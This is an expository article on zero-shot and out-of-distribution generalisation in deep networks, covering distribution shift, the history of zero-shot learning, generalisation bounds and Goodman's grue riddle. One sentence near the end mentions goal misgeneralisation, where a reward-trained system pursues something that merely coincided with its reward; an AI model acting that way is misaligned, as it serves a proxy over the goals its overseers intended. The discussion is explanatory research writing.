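# Zero-shot and out-of-distribution generalisation in deep networks: what is known and why it remains poorly understood

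## What it means for a network to generalise

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give good answers on inputs it was not trained on. Most current AI systems are deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values. Almost everything people want from these networks depends on generalisation, since people already have the answers to the training examples.

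Deep networks often generalise further than anyone planned. A language model can summarise an article or translate a sentence without having been trained on labelled summaries or translations. Yet the same kind of system can fail on an input that a person would find easy. A model performs a task zero-shot if it has had no labelled examples of that task, either in training or in the prompt. Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source than the training data. A small image classifier is enough to explain the ideas behind both terms.

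### Weights, loss and error

A network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs might take as input a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 12,288 numbers. The output is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability that the picture shows a dog. The network computes this output through a series of layers, and is called "deep" if it has many. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and puts them through a simple non-linear function. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, liken such a network to a polynomial fit, and consider the comparison fair for a single task with plenty of labelled examples. The comparison leaves out that the network also builds an internal description of its input, called a representation, which engineers can reuse for other tasks.

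Training sets the weights. Someone collects pictures, labels each one "cat" or "dog", and chooses a loss function, a rule that scores how bad an answer is by comparing it with the correct label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In practice people use a smoother loss, which shrinks as the network puts more probability on the correct label. With a smoother loss, a computer can calculate which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. Training changes the weights slightly in those directions and repeats this many times.

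Write $f$ for the trained network, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ for the $n$ labelled pictures and $\ell$ for the loss. The average loss on the training pictures is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Statisticians call this the empirical risk. With the crude loss it is simply the training error, the share of training pictures that the network gets wrong. It is easy to compute, but a user cares about pictures still to come, and to define the error on those one has to assume something about where pictures come from. The usual assumption is that there is a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of picture and label, the training distribution, and that the training examples are independent random draws from it. The expected error under $P$ is then

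$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

the average loss over everything that $P$ can produce, weighted by how likely $P$ is to produce it. The difference $R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f)$ is the generalisation gap.

Suppose the network gets 20 of 1,000 training pictures wrong, a training error of 2%. We can't compute $R_P$ exactly because we don't know $P$, but we can estimate it using fresh pictures from the same source. If the network gets 100 of 2,000 fresh pictures wrong, its expected error is about 5%, give or take a percentage point, and the gap is about 3 points. A program that stored the training pictures with their labels and guessed on everything else would have a training error of zero and an expected error of about 50%. A coin toss would have an error of about 50% on both and almost no gap, so a small gap means a small expected error only if the training error is also small.

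### Same source, different source, different task

The question of whether the classifier will work can mean whether it will work on new photographs from the same source as its training set. These photographs are in-distribution, and the generalisation gap is how much worse the network does on them than on the training set.

It can also mean asking about cartoons, or about pictures from a cheap doorbell camera. The task is the same, but the examples now come from another distribution $Q$, the test distribution. The difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the expected error under $Q$ as

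$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where $\Delta$ is the price of changing distributions. The equation is bookkeeping, since it merely gives the difference a name, but it marks where classical theory stops. That theory concerns the step from training error to $R_P$, and has nothing to offer on $\Delta$ without further assumptions. The price can even be negative, if the new pictures happen to be easier.

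The question can also be whether the network could perform a different task, such as judging whether the animal is asleep. A network can perform a new task only if there is some way to specify it. The cat-and-dog network cannot do this, because it has only one output and its user has no way to indicate that the output should now mean something else.

Zhao and Ting reserve "generalise" for new examples from the training distribution and "transfer" for cases where the task, instrument or population has changed. They note that other writers often use the two words interchangeably.

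### Kinds of distribution shift

A labelled example consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$, so the inputs, the labels or the relationship between them can change from one distribution to another. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, sorts the main cases by what stays fixed. The table applies the textbook's definitions to the cat-and-dog classifier and adds the case of inputs that the training distribution could not have produced.

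| Shift | What stays fixed | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(y \mid x)$, the right label for a given picture | $P(x)$, the mix of pictures | Photographs in training, cartoons in use |
| Label shift | $P(x \mid y)$, how cats look and how dogs look | $P(y)$, the share of each label | Half the training pictures show dogs; at a kennel nine in ten do |
| Concept shift | Nothing need stay fixed | $P(y \mid x)$, the right label itself | The user now wants white animals told from black ones |
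| Shift outside the support | Nothing need stay fixed | The set of possible inputs | Close-ups where a face fills the picture, from a source that training never covered |

Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input. Diseases cause symptoms, so the textbook treats a rise in an illness as label shift: more patients have the illness, but its symptoms look the same as before. Its example of concept shift is soft drinks, because the right word for the same drink differs across regions of the United States, though such a shift seems odd for a label like "cat".

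Real shifts can be harder to spot. The same authors once advised a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients but struggled to get blood from healthy older men, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would separate sick from healthy among real patients. A shortcut is a feature like these, which predicts the label in the training data but not in the test distribution.

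The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Shift outside the support overlaps with the other kinds of shift. Cartoons, for example, are a covariate shift, and they also lie outside the support if the training source yields only photographs. Shift outside the support deserves its own name because no amount of data from the same source will include examples like the test ones, whereas a large enough training set eventually would if the test inputs were inside the support.

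The terms for distribution shift become unreliable outside the training distribution's support. As *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out, the training distribution $P$ fixes $P(y \mid x)$ only for inputs that it can produce. A distribution of photographs contains no labelling rule for cartoons, so $P$ alone cannot settle whether the rule has changed. Calling the move from photographs to cartoons a covariate shift assumes that a cartoon cat counts as a cat, which is a reasonable judgement but comes from outside the data. Zhao similarly complains that people name a shift without checking whether the part that is supposed to stay stable does.

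### What "zero-shot" has meant

In an early paper on tasks without examples, *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) imagined an agent that receives a specification of a problem before attempting it, with very few examples or none. They tried the idea on character recognition and on a ranking problem in drug discovery. A year later, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues used the name that stuck. They wanted a classifier that could name classes missing from its training examples, so they described every class, seen or unseen, by a list of properties. In their toy example, the properties are whether an animal has fur, has a tail, breathes under water, eats meat and moves slowly. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a dog is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The system learns to predict these properties from the input, then picks the class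 whose list is closest. Because it can learn about fur and tails from other animals, it has a good chance of naming a dog without having been trained on a picture of one.

The zebra is a common example of zero-shot recognition. *Hierarchical Prototype Learning for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2019) explains that someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can recognise a zebra from a description alone.

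Palatucci and colleagues tested their method on brain scans of nine people thinking about 60 different words. They trained the system on the scans for 58 words, had it match the two remaining scans to the two remaining words, and repeated this for every possible pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The system averaged 80.9% when the property lists came from people's answers to 218 questions, and 69.7% when they came from counts of which words occur together in text. *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) applied the same principle to over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using 85 attributes. Writing out attributes by hand is laborious, and *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues, 2013) avoided it by taking all knowledge of the unseen classes from large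 bodies of unlabelled text.

In this line of work, the task was always to name a class, and the experimenters made the class new by removing it from the training examples.

The term took on a wider meaning with language models, and three definitions help explain the change. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large, general body of data, which for a language model mostly means predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it changes the weights again. Prompting puts instructions, and any examples, in the input without changing the weights.

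Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They argued that learning a single task amounts to estimating $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, but a general system should estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$ because it must also take account of which task to perform. Ordinary language can express the task in the same string of symbols as the input. They pretrained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents and then tested it without changing its weights. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it scored 55 on F1, which measures overlap with the reference answers. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples.

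A year later the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), defined three settings by the number of examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction in natural language and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several. The model's weights stay fixed in all three. In the paper's illustration, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), the zero-shot prompt is "Translate English to French: cheese =>", and the one-shot version adds the example "sea otter => loutre de mer" before "cheese =>". OpenAI's paper on its image model CLIP used "zero-shot" in a similarly broad sense in computer vision, to mean generalising to unseen datasets rather than unseen classes.

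Zero-shot in the wider sense gives less assurance that a task is new to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, but the pretraining text may contain plenty. Radford and colleagues print sentences from their own training data in which a French phrase appears beside its English translation. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes an intermediate case, in which a model of 137 billion weights was fine-tuned on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions. For the test on natural language inference (roughly, whether one statement follows from another), the fine-tuning data excluded every dataset of that type, so the task was new to the fine-tuning stage but not necessarily to pretraining.

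### Out-of-distribution compared with what

"Out-of-distribution" describes a relation between two distributions, the one a network was trained on and the one it is tested on. A cartoon cat is out-of-distribution for a network trained on photographs but not for one trained on cartoons. A claim that a model "works out-of-distribution" is therefore incomplete unless both distributions are specified.

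Being out-of-distribution is also a matter of degree. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of photographs and 30% of cartoons. If a tenth of the pictures in use are cartoons, its expected error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%, and this rises smoothly to 30% as the share of cartoons grows. Whether an input lies inside the support of the training distribution gives a sharper distinction, but not always a useful one. For example, some test sets replace unusual words with a placeholder string that occurred only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text. The string was inside the support, yet Radford and colleagues count it among the features that made those tests significantly out-of-distribution.

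Broad pretraining makes it harder to compare the training and test distributions. Zhao describes the pretraining distribution as a weighted mixture of many sources, which makes many test distributions less unusual than they would be for a narrowly trained model. But people evaluating a large language model usually know little about this mixture, so they cannot easily tell which test distributions it covers.

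Zero-shot and out-of-distribution generalisation are also separate properties. When the cat-and-dog classifier is tested on cartoons, the data is OOD but the task is the one it was trained on. A language model that translates an everyday sentence when given only an instruction is working zero-shot, but the text may be very similar to its pretraining data.

### The puzzle

Zhao and Ting note that a single pretrained language model can translate, answer questions, summarise and write code, but they judge that robust transfer is still uncommon outside language, even in vision and the physical sciences. Failures of generalisation are hard to foresee. Dive into Deep Learning describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars that engineers trained partly on images from a game engine. It did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn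 every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

Mathematical guarantees cover little of zero-shot or out-of-distribution generalisation. Most apply only when the test and training distributions are the same, and even then they are usually too loose to explain the accuracy of deep networks. When the distributions differ, a guarantee requires an assumption about how they are related, and nobody knows quite which assumption holds for a model pretrained on a large part of the web. Researchers can therefore measure that a network works on some unfamiliar task or data source, often to their surprise, but they cannot derive that it should or predict where it will stop working.

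## Guarantees for new data of the same kind, and why they explain little

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data, and it holds with high probability over the draw of the training examples. The classical bounds work well for simple models with few adjustable values, but for deep networks they are far too large to be useful. Later attempts to improve them have had mixed success.

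### A bound for a finite set of networks

Suppose someone chooses a cat-and-dog network $f$ before looking at any of the $n$ labelled pictures, and counts each mistake as a loss of 1. Each picture is then like one toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R_P(f)$, and the training error $\hat{R}(f)$ is the share of tosses that landed that way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far this share can fall below the true probability:

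$$\Pr\left[R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f) \ge t\right] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 50,000 pictures, the gap exceeds 0.55 percentage points at most 5% of the time.

Unfortunately, nobody chooses a trained network in advance. Training selects it for its success on these very pictures, so its training error may be flattering. The usual remedy is to prove something about every network that training could have selected. Call this set the hypothesis class $H$, and suppose it has $|H|$ members. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance that any network in $H$ has a gap of $t$ or more is at most $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the result that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $H$ satisfies

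$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on $|H|$ only through its logarithm, so it can be useful even when the class is very large, but neural networks are too large even for this. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the logarithm of that is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples, the square-root term is about 15, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1,500 percentage points above the training error. Such a bound is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the square-root term to 10 percentage points would take about 1.1 billion examples.

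If the weights can take any real value, $H$ is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension then replaces $\ln|H|$. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The resulting penalty grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For one common type of network, a standard version of this penalty is proportional to depth times width divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For a network with 5 layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples, this gives about 21 before any constant factor.

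Both results are examples of uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to expected error for all functions in the class at once. This makes the proof simple, but the bound has to cover the worst function in the class even if training would never select it.

### Networks that fit random labels

The networks that training can reach may form a much simpler class than the number of weights suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. The random labels had no relation to the photographs, yet a network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy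 was 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but it got 85.75% of the test photographs right.

A larger network also fitted 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, a much bigger dataset with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks fitted images of pure noise as well. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can assign any labels to $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each.

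The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, the same training method and the same photographs. The gap was 14 points in one and 90 in the other, so nothing that the runs had in common can explain why the first gap was small. This disposes of several explanations:

- **VC dimension** depends only on the class of functions, and so does the number of weights.
- **Rademacher complexity** measures how well a class can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, which gives a useless bound.
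- **Uniform stability** measures how much a training method's output can change when someone replaces one example. It is a property of the method and takes no account of how the labels relate to the images.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the networks that training can reach do not form a simple class. If they did, the gap between training and test error would have to be small even for random labels. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would have been high too, but it was almost zero.

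Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions by means such as a penalty on large weights, also explains little. Switching off the regularisers lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.05% to 85.75%, and a network on ImageNet still fitted about 90% of random labels with some regularisers on. Regularisation therefore helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels, or on which network training finds among the many that fit the data.

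### Bounds that get worse with more data

Researchers then tried bounds that depend on the trained network's weights. These bounds typically use the distance of the weights from their random starting values and the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most that the layer can stretch an input. Zhang and colleagues had already shown, with a simpler kind of model, that smaller weights do not always mean lower test error. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits, the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution, a measure of the size of its weights, rose from about 220 to 390.

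Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. They stopped training once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. With $n$ examples, test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, while two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut test error by more than 60% but made the bounds nearly five times as large. The older VC bound is huge, but it shrinks with more data. The newer bounds replace the number of weights with norms that grow with the training set. They behaved better when each update used a large batch of examples.

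Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence itself, and constructed a simple case to prove it. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number $D$ of noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal $2y\mathbf{u}$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise coordinates are random numbers, unrelated to the label, whose squares add up to about 32. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Its weights start at zero, and training adds $y$ times the input to them for each example. After $n$ examples, the signal weights are $2n\mathbf{u}$, and the noise weights are the sum of the examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

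The arithmetic for three kinds of input shows what happens:

| Input | Signal contributes | Noise contributes | Total, counted towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | About 0, since its noise is unrelated to the stored noise | About 4, right |
| Training example | 4 | About 32, since its noise matches its own stored copy | About 36, right |
| Training example with the sign of its noise flipped | 4 | About −32 | About −28, wrong |

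The classifier makes almost no mistakes on new data, but it gets every example wrong in the flipped version of its training set. The flipped set is just as likely to be drawn from $P$ as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of datasets, but the excluded datasets must be the same for every classifier. It can't exclude every classifier's flipped set, because there are too many of them and they are ordinary datasets. Some classifier with an expected error near zero therefore has 100% error on one of the remaining datasets, so the bound must be nearly 1. The proof still works if the hypothesis class is restricted to classifiers that this training method outputs and that are nearly perfect on new data.

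The same thing happened with a neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained one with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two spheres a point was on, where the spheres had radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that the solutions found by training generalise because they are simple on a large scale, but are full of tiny irregularities around the training points.

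Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns bounds on the difference between training and expected error in either direction, although they show that the usual one-sided bounds also fail in their examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The result is also consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for a problem to be learnable. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary in that sense and still fail to explain how a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

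### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The derivation of the first bound gave every network in $H$ an equal share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. The shares need not be equal. Someone can assign each network a share $\pi(f)$ before seeing the data, as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. The same steps then give

$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

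The function $\pi$ is called a prior, and a natural choice favours networks with short descriptions. If a compression program fixed in advance can store a network in $b$ bits, the prior assigns that network a share of roughly $2^{-b}$, and $\ln(1/\pi(f))$ is about $0.69b$. The number of weights before compression no longer matters. If the million-weight network from the earlier example compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 50,000 training examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the penalty falls from about 15 to about 0.26. If the compressed network has a training error of 2%, its expected error is at most about 28%, which is a loose bound but no longer a vacuous one.

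Such a bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all can almost never be described in fewer bits. The penalty is then more than 1, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from a single network to a probability distribution over networks. The penalty depends on how far this distribution is from the prior. It can be small when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because the weights then don't need to be specified precisely.

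Researchers often have to modify a network before they can prove a good bound for it. In the signal-and-noise example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a tiny classifier with an excellent bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove that this guarantee cannot carry over to the original classifier. They suspect that many successful bounds work this way, with compression or added randomness removing the irregularities left by training.

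### From digits to language models

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network with random noise in its weights, trained on MNIST. Later work brought the MNIST bound close to the real error, but bounds were looser for harder images. For a 2022 compression method on CIFAR-10, two later papers report different bounds, 16.6% and 58.2%, presumably for different versions of the method.

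*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) lists further problems that language models pose. The tokens (pieces of text) in a document are not independent of one another, the usual loss has no upper limit, and the models have far more weights than image classifiers. The paper obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by treating whole documents as the independent examples, but the bounds required compressing the models so severely that they produced ungrammatical text.

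Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents, which gave them 1.2 trillion examples. This allowed much milder compression, and they used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with about 2 bits per weight. By the simple formula above, the penalty is roughly 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight model and 20 points for the 70-billion-weight model. However, the bound averages over contexts that occur in the data, with only the next token drawn afresh, so it does not cover new contexts, even from the same source. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with average zero-shot accuracy on other tasks.

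Bounds also exist for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training stage after pretraining in which a model tries problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compressed only the change that this training made to a base model with 4 billion weights. They first trained a teacher model in the ordinary way, then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The whole update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. For mathematics, 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems give a penalty of just under 8 points.

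Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy. The guarantee applies to the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The proof also assumes that the base model was fixed before the problems were sampled, which would be false if pretraining had included some of them.

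Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, derive a bound without compressing the network. They use the values in its last hidden layer as a representation of each image, and classify the image by a vote among the training images with the most similar representations. Their bound adds up three quantities, each with a statistical margin: how often this vote is wrong on held-out images, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network's answers change when a fifth of the training data is left out. The bound applies to the original network, but computing it requires training five more.

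| Network and data | What the bound applies to | Measured error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST (2017) | Network with random noise in its weights | About 2.5% | About 17% |
| Small network, MNIST (2021) | Network with random noise in its weights | About 1.4% | About 2.3% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights (2024) | Compressed model predicting the next token in known contexts | — | 47.5% |
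| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights (2024) | The same | — | 58.3% |
| Four-billion-weight model after reinforcement learning (2026) | Compressed student | Varies by subject | 6–11 points above the measured error |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 (2026) | Original network | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (2026) | Original network | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| DINOv2, ImageNet (2026) | Vote among similar images, using a pretrained network's representation | 20.9% | 23.1% |

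CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. A small vision transformer with 37.1% test error on the same data got an error bound of 99.3%, so the method does not work for every network.

### Whether such bounds explain anything

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that bounds of this kind already account for much of what people find puzzling. On this view, the random-label experiment refuted only theories based on the size of the hypothesis class, because a learner with an enormous class can still generalise if it prefers simple functions among those that fit. Wilson illustrates this with a model nobody considers mysterious, a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a heavier penalty on higher powers. Given points near a straight line, it fits a nearly straight line, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson also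 reproduces the experiments with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical model much older than modern deep learning.

Compression bounds guarantee that a network will generalise if it fits its data and has a short description. Wilson says some recent bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger trained networks can be more compressible. Wilson also cites 2025 work by Finzi and others as evidence that the framework is consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and amount of training data.

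The critics reply that a bound can certify a network without explaining it. For example, with 10,000 new labelled test examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the expected error within about 1.2 points of the test error. This is tighter than all but one of the bounds in the table, but it doesn't explain why the network works. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their own proof belongs to this tradition of testing on held-out data, though their experiments give it some explanatory value. When they added a training penalty that pushed apart the representations of images in the same class, networks still fitted nearly all their training data, but test accuracy fell sharply.

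Similarly, a compression bound takes the network's short description as given and does not explain why training finds a network that has one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

Another complaint, made by Zhang and Louis in a 2025 position paper, is that many measures of complexity are fragile. Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments support this, since the batch size affected whether the bounds grew with more data. The LLaMA2 figures show a related weakness, because the larger model predicts text better but has the worse guarantee, so the bound would be a poor guide to which model to use. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds.

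Wilson is right that a network with far more weights than examples can generalise without contradicting any theorem. But most of the tight guarantees are for modified networks or depend on held-out data. An explanation would have to derive good generalisation from the architecture, the data and the training method alone, and none of these guarantees does so.

### The assumption they share

All these proofs rest on something like the coin-toss argument, in which the training examples and the new examples come from the same distribution $P$. They don't limit how much the error could rise on a different distribution, and better compression doesn't change this. For example, a network with an error bound of 1% on photographs could get every cartoon wrong.

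Zhu and colleagues state a version of their theorem for a changed distribution, but it requires labelled problems from the new one. Since the model is already fixed when those problems arrive, the compression penalty disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains, so the theorem in effect describes evaluation on a test set. They applied it to all twelve ways of training on one of their four subjects and testing on another. After training on mathematics, the guaranteed accuracy in general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's measured accuracy, while after training on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4 points below the base model's measured accuracy. The original bounds gave no way to predict which of these outcomes to expect.

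Göring and colleagues also report bounds for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs on which the same classifiers make more mistakes. For their best representation, the error rose from 20.9% to 37.5% and the bound from 23.1% to 43.0%. They needed labelled photographs from ImageNet-V2 to calculate the second bound.

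## Why the training data do not settle behaviour on other data

Many different rules fit any set of training examples, and rules that agree on all of those examples can give opposite answers elsewhere. Philosophers described this problem long before deep networks existed, and the no-free-lunch theorem is its mathematical counterpart in machine learning. Researchers can also measure its effects, because networks trained in the same way on the same data can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

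### Goodman's riddle

In the 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing examined before some future date t is grue if and only if it is green, and anything else is grue if and only if it is blue. If every emerald examined so far was green, each was also grue, because it was examined before t. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines until after t, which would be blue under the first and green under the second.

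Under Goodman's definition of grue, an emerald dug up after the chosen date, t, could have been blue all along. Many retellings have emeralds change colour on that date, but *Goodman's original definition of grue*, a web page that compares the wording in different editions of the book, points out that Goodman required no such change. His version is closer to machine learning, where the training examples stay the same and the uncertainty concerns other examples.

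### The red pixel

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) restate the riddle for a network that tells cats from dogs. The network does extremely well on its training distribution, but the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. It then receives a photograph in which that pixel is yellow.

Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule is $x$. An alternative rule is $x$ XOR $y$ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1.

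| Photograph | $x$ | $y$ | Answer of "cat or dog" ($x$) | Answer of "cat or dog XOR pixel colour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | 0 | 0 | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | 1 | 0 | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | 0 | 1 | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | 1 | 1 | Dog | Cat |

The two rules have the same training error and the same expected error $R_P$, because the training distribution yields only red pixels. No test on new photographs from that distribution could therefore distinguish them. If every photograph in the test distribution has a yellow pixel, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong.

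Aaronson and colleagues consider the two rules nearly equally easy for a network to represent. They also say that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail like this. However, classical learning theory can't explain why it wouldn't. Even when the training distribution, the test distribution, the examples and the hypothesis class are all fixed, success still depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning which of the rules that fit the examples it favours.

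A rival rule can use anything that stayed constant in training, not just the pixel. If $m$ possible inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution, there are $2^m$ ways to label them with two classes, and all of them are compatible with perfect in-distribution performance. Goals are ambiguous in the same way. A system trained by reward may pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

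### Why simplicity is not a complete answer

Goodman argued that a rule's simplicity depends on the language it is stated in, so a preference for simpler rules does not by itself exclude the rival rule. The word "bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" means "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so "all emeralds are green" is the more complicated hypothesis because it has to mention t.

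The same reversal works for the classifier. Suppose a program recodes each photograph's two features as $u = x$ XOR $y$ and $y$. This loses no information, since $x = u$ XOR $y$. The rival rule is now $u$, while "cat or dog" has become $u$ XOR $y$. A learner biased towards rules with fewer inputs will pick the intended rule in the original coding and the rival in the new one.

A real network receives pixels, not ready-made features like $x$. Its parameterisation, meaning the way its weights determine the function it computes, serves as the language in which rules are simple or complicated. Aaronson and colleagues observe that one could imagine a parameterisation in which the XOR rule was natural and "cat or dog" was complicated. A network built that way would learn the XOR rule from the same photographs.

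Even a formal measure of simplicity depends on the choice of language. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. Switching to another language changes this length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. The constant hardly matters when comparing a short rule with a million random labels, but it can change whether "green" or "grue" counts as simpler, because their complexities differ so little.

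According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman thought the only reason to favour "green" was that it is entrenched in our practices, perhaps through historical accident. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) takes a less pessimistic view, arguing that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. This seems right, but speakers of the grue language would make no wrong predictions until t. Similarly, training data alone cannot show that a network has the wrong parameterisation. Engineers do have other evidence, since they have kept the architectures that worked on many earlier problems, but this is also a kind of entrenchment.

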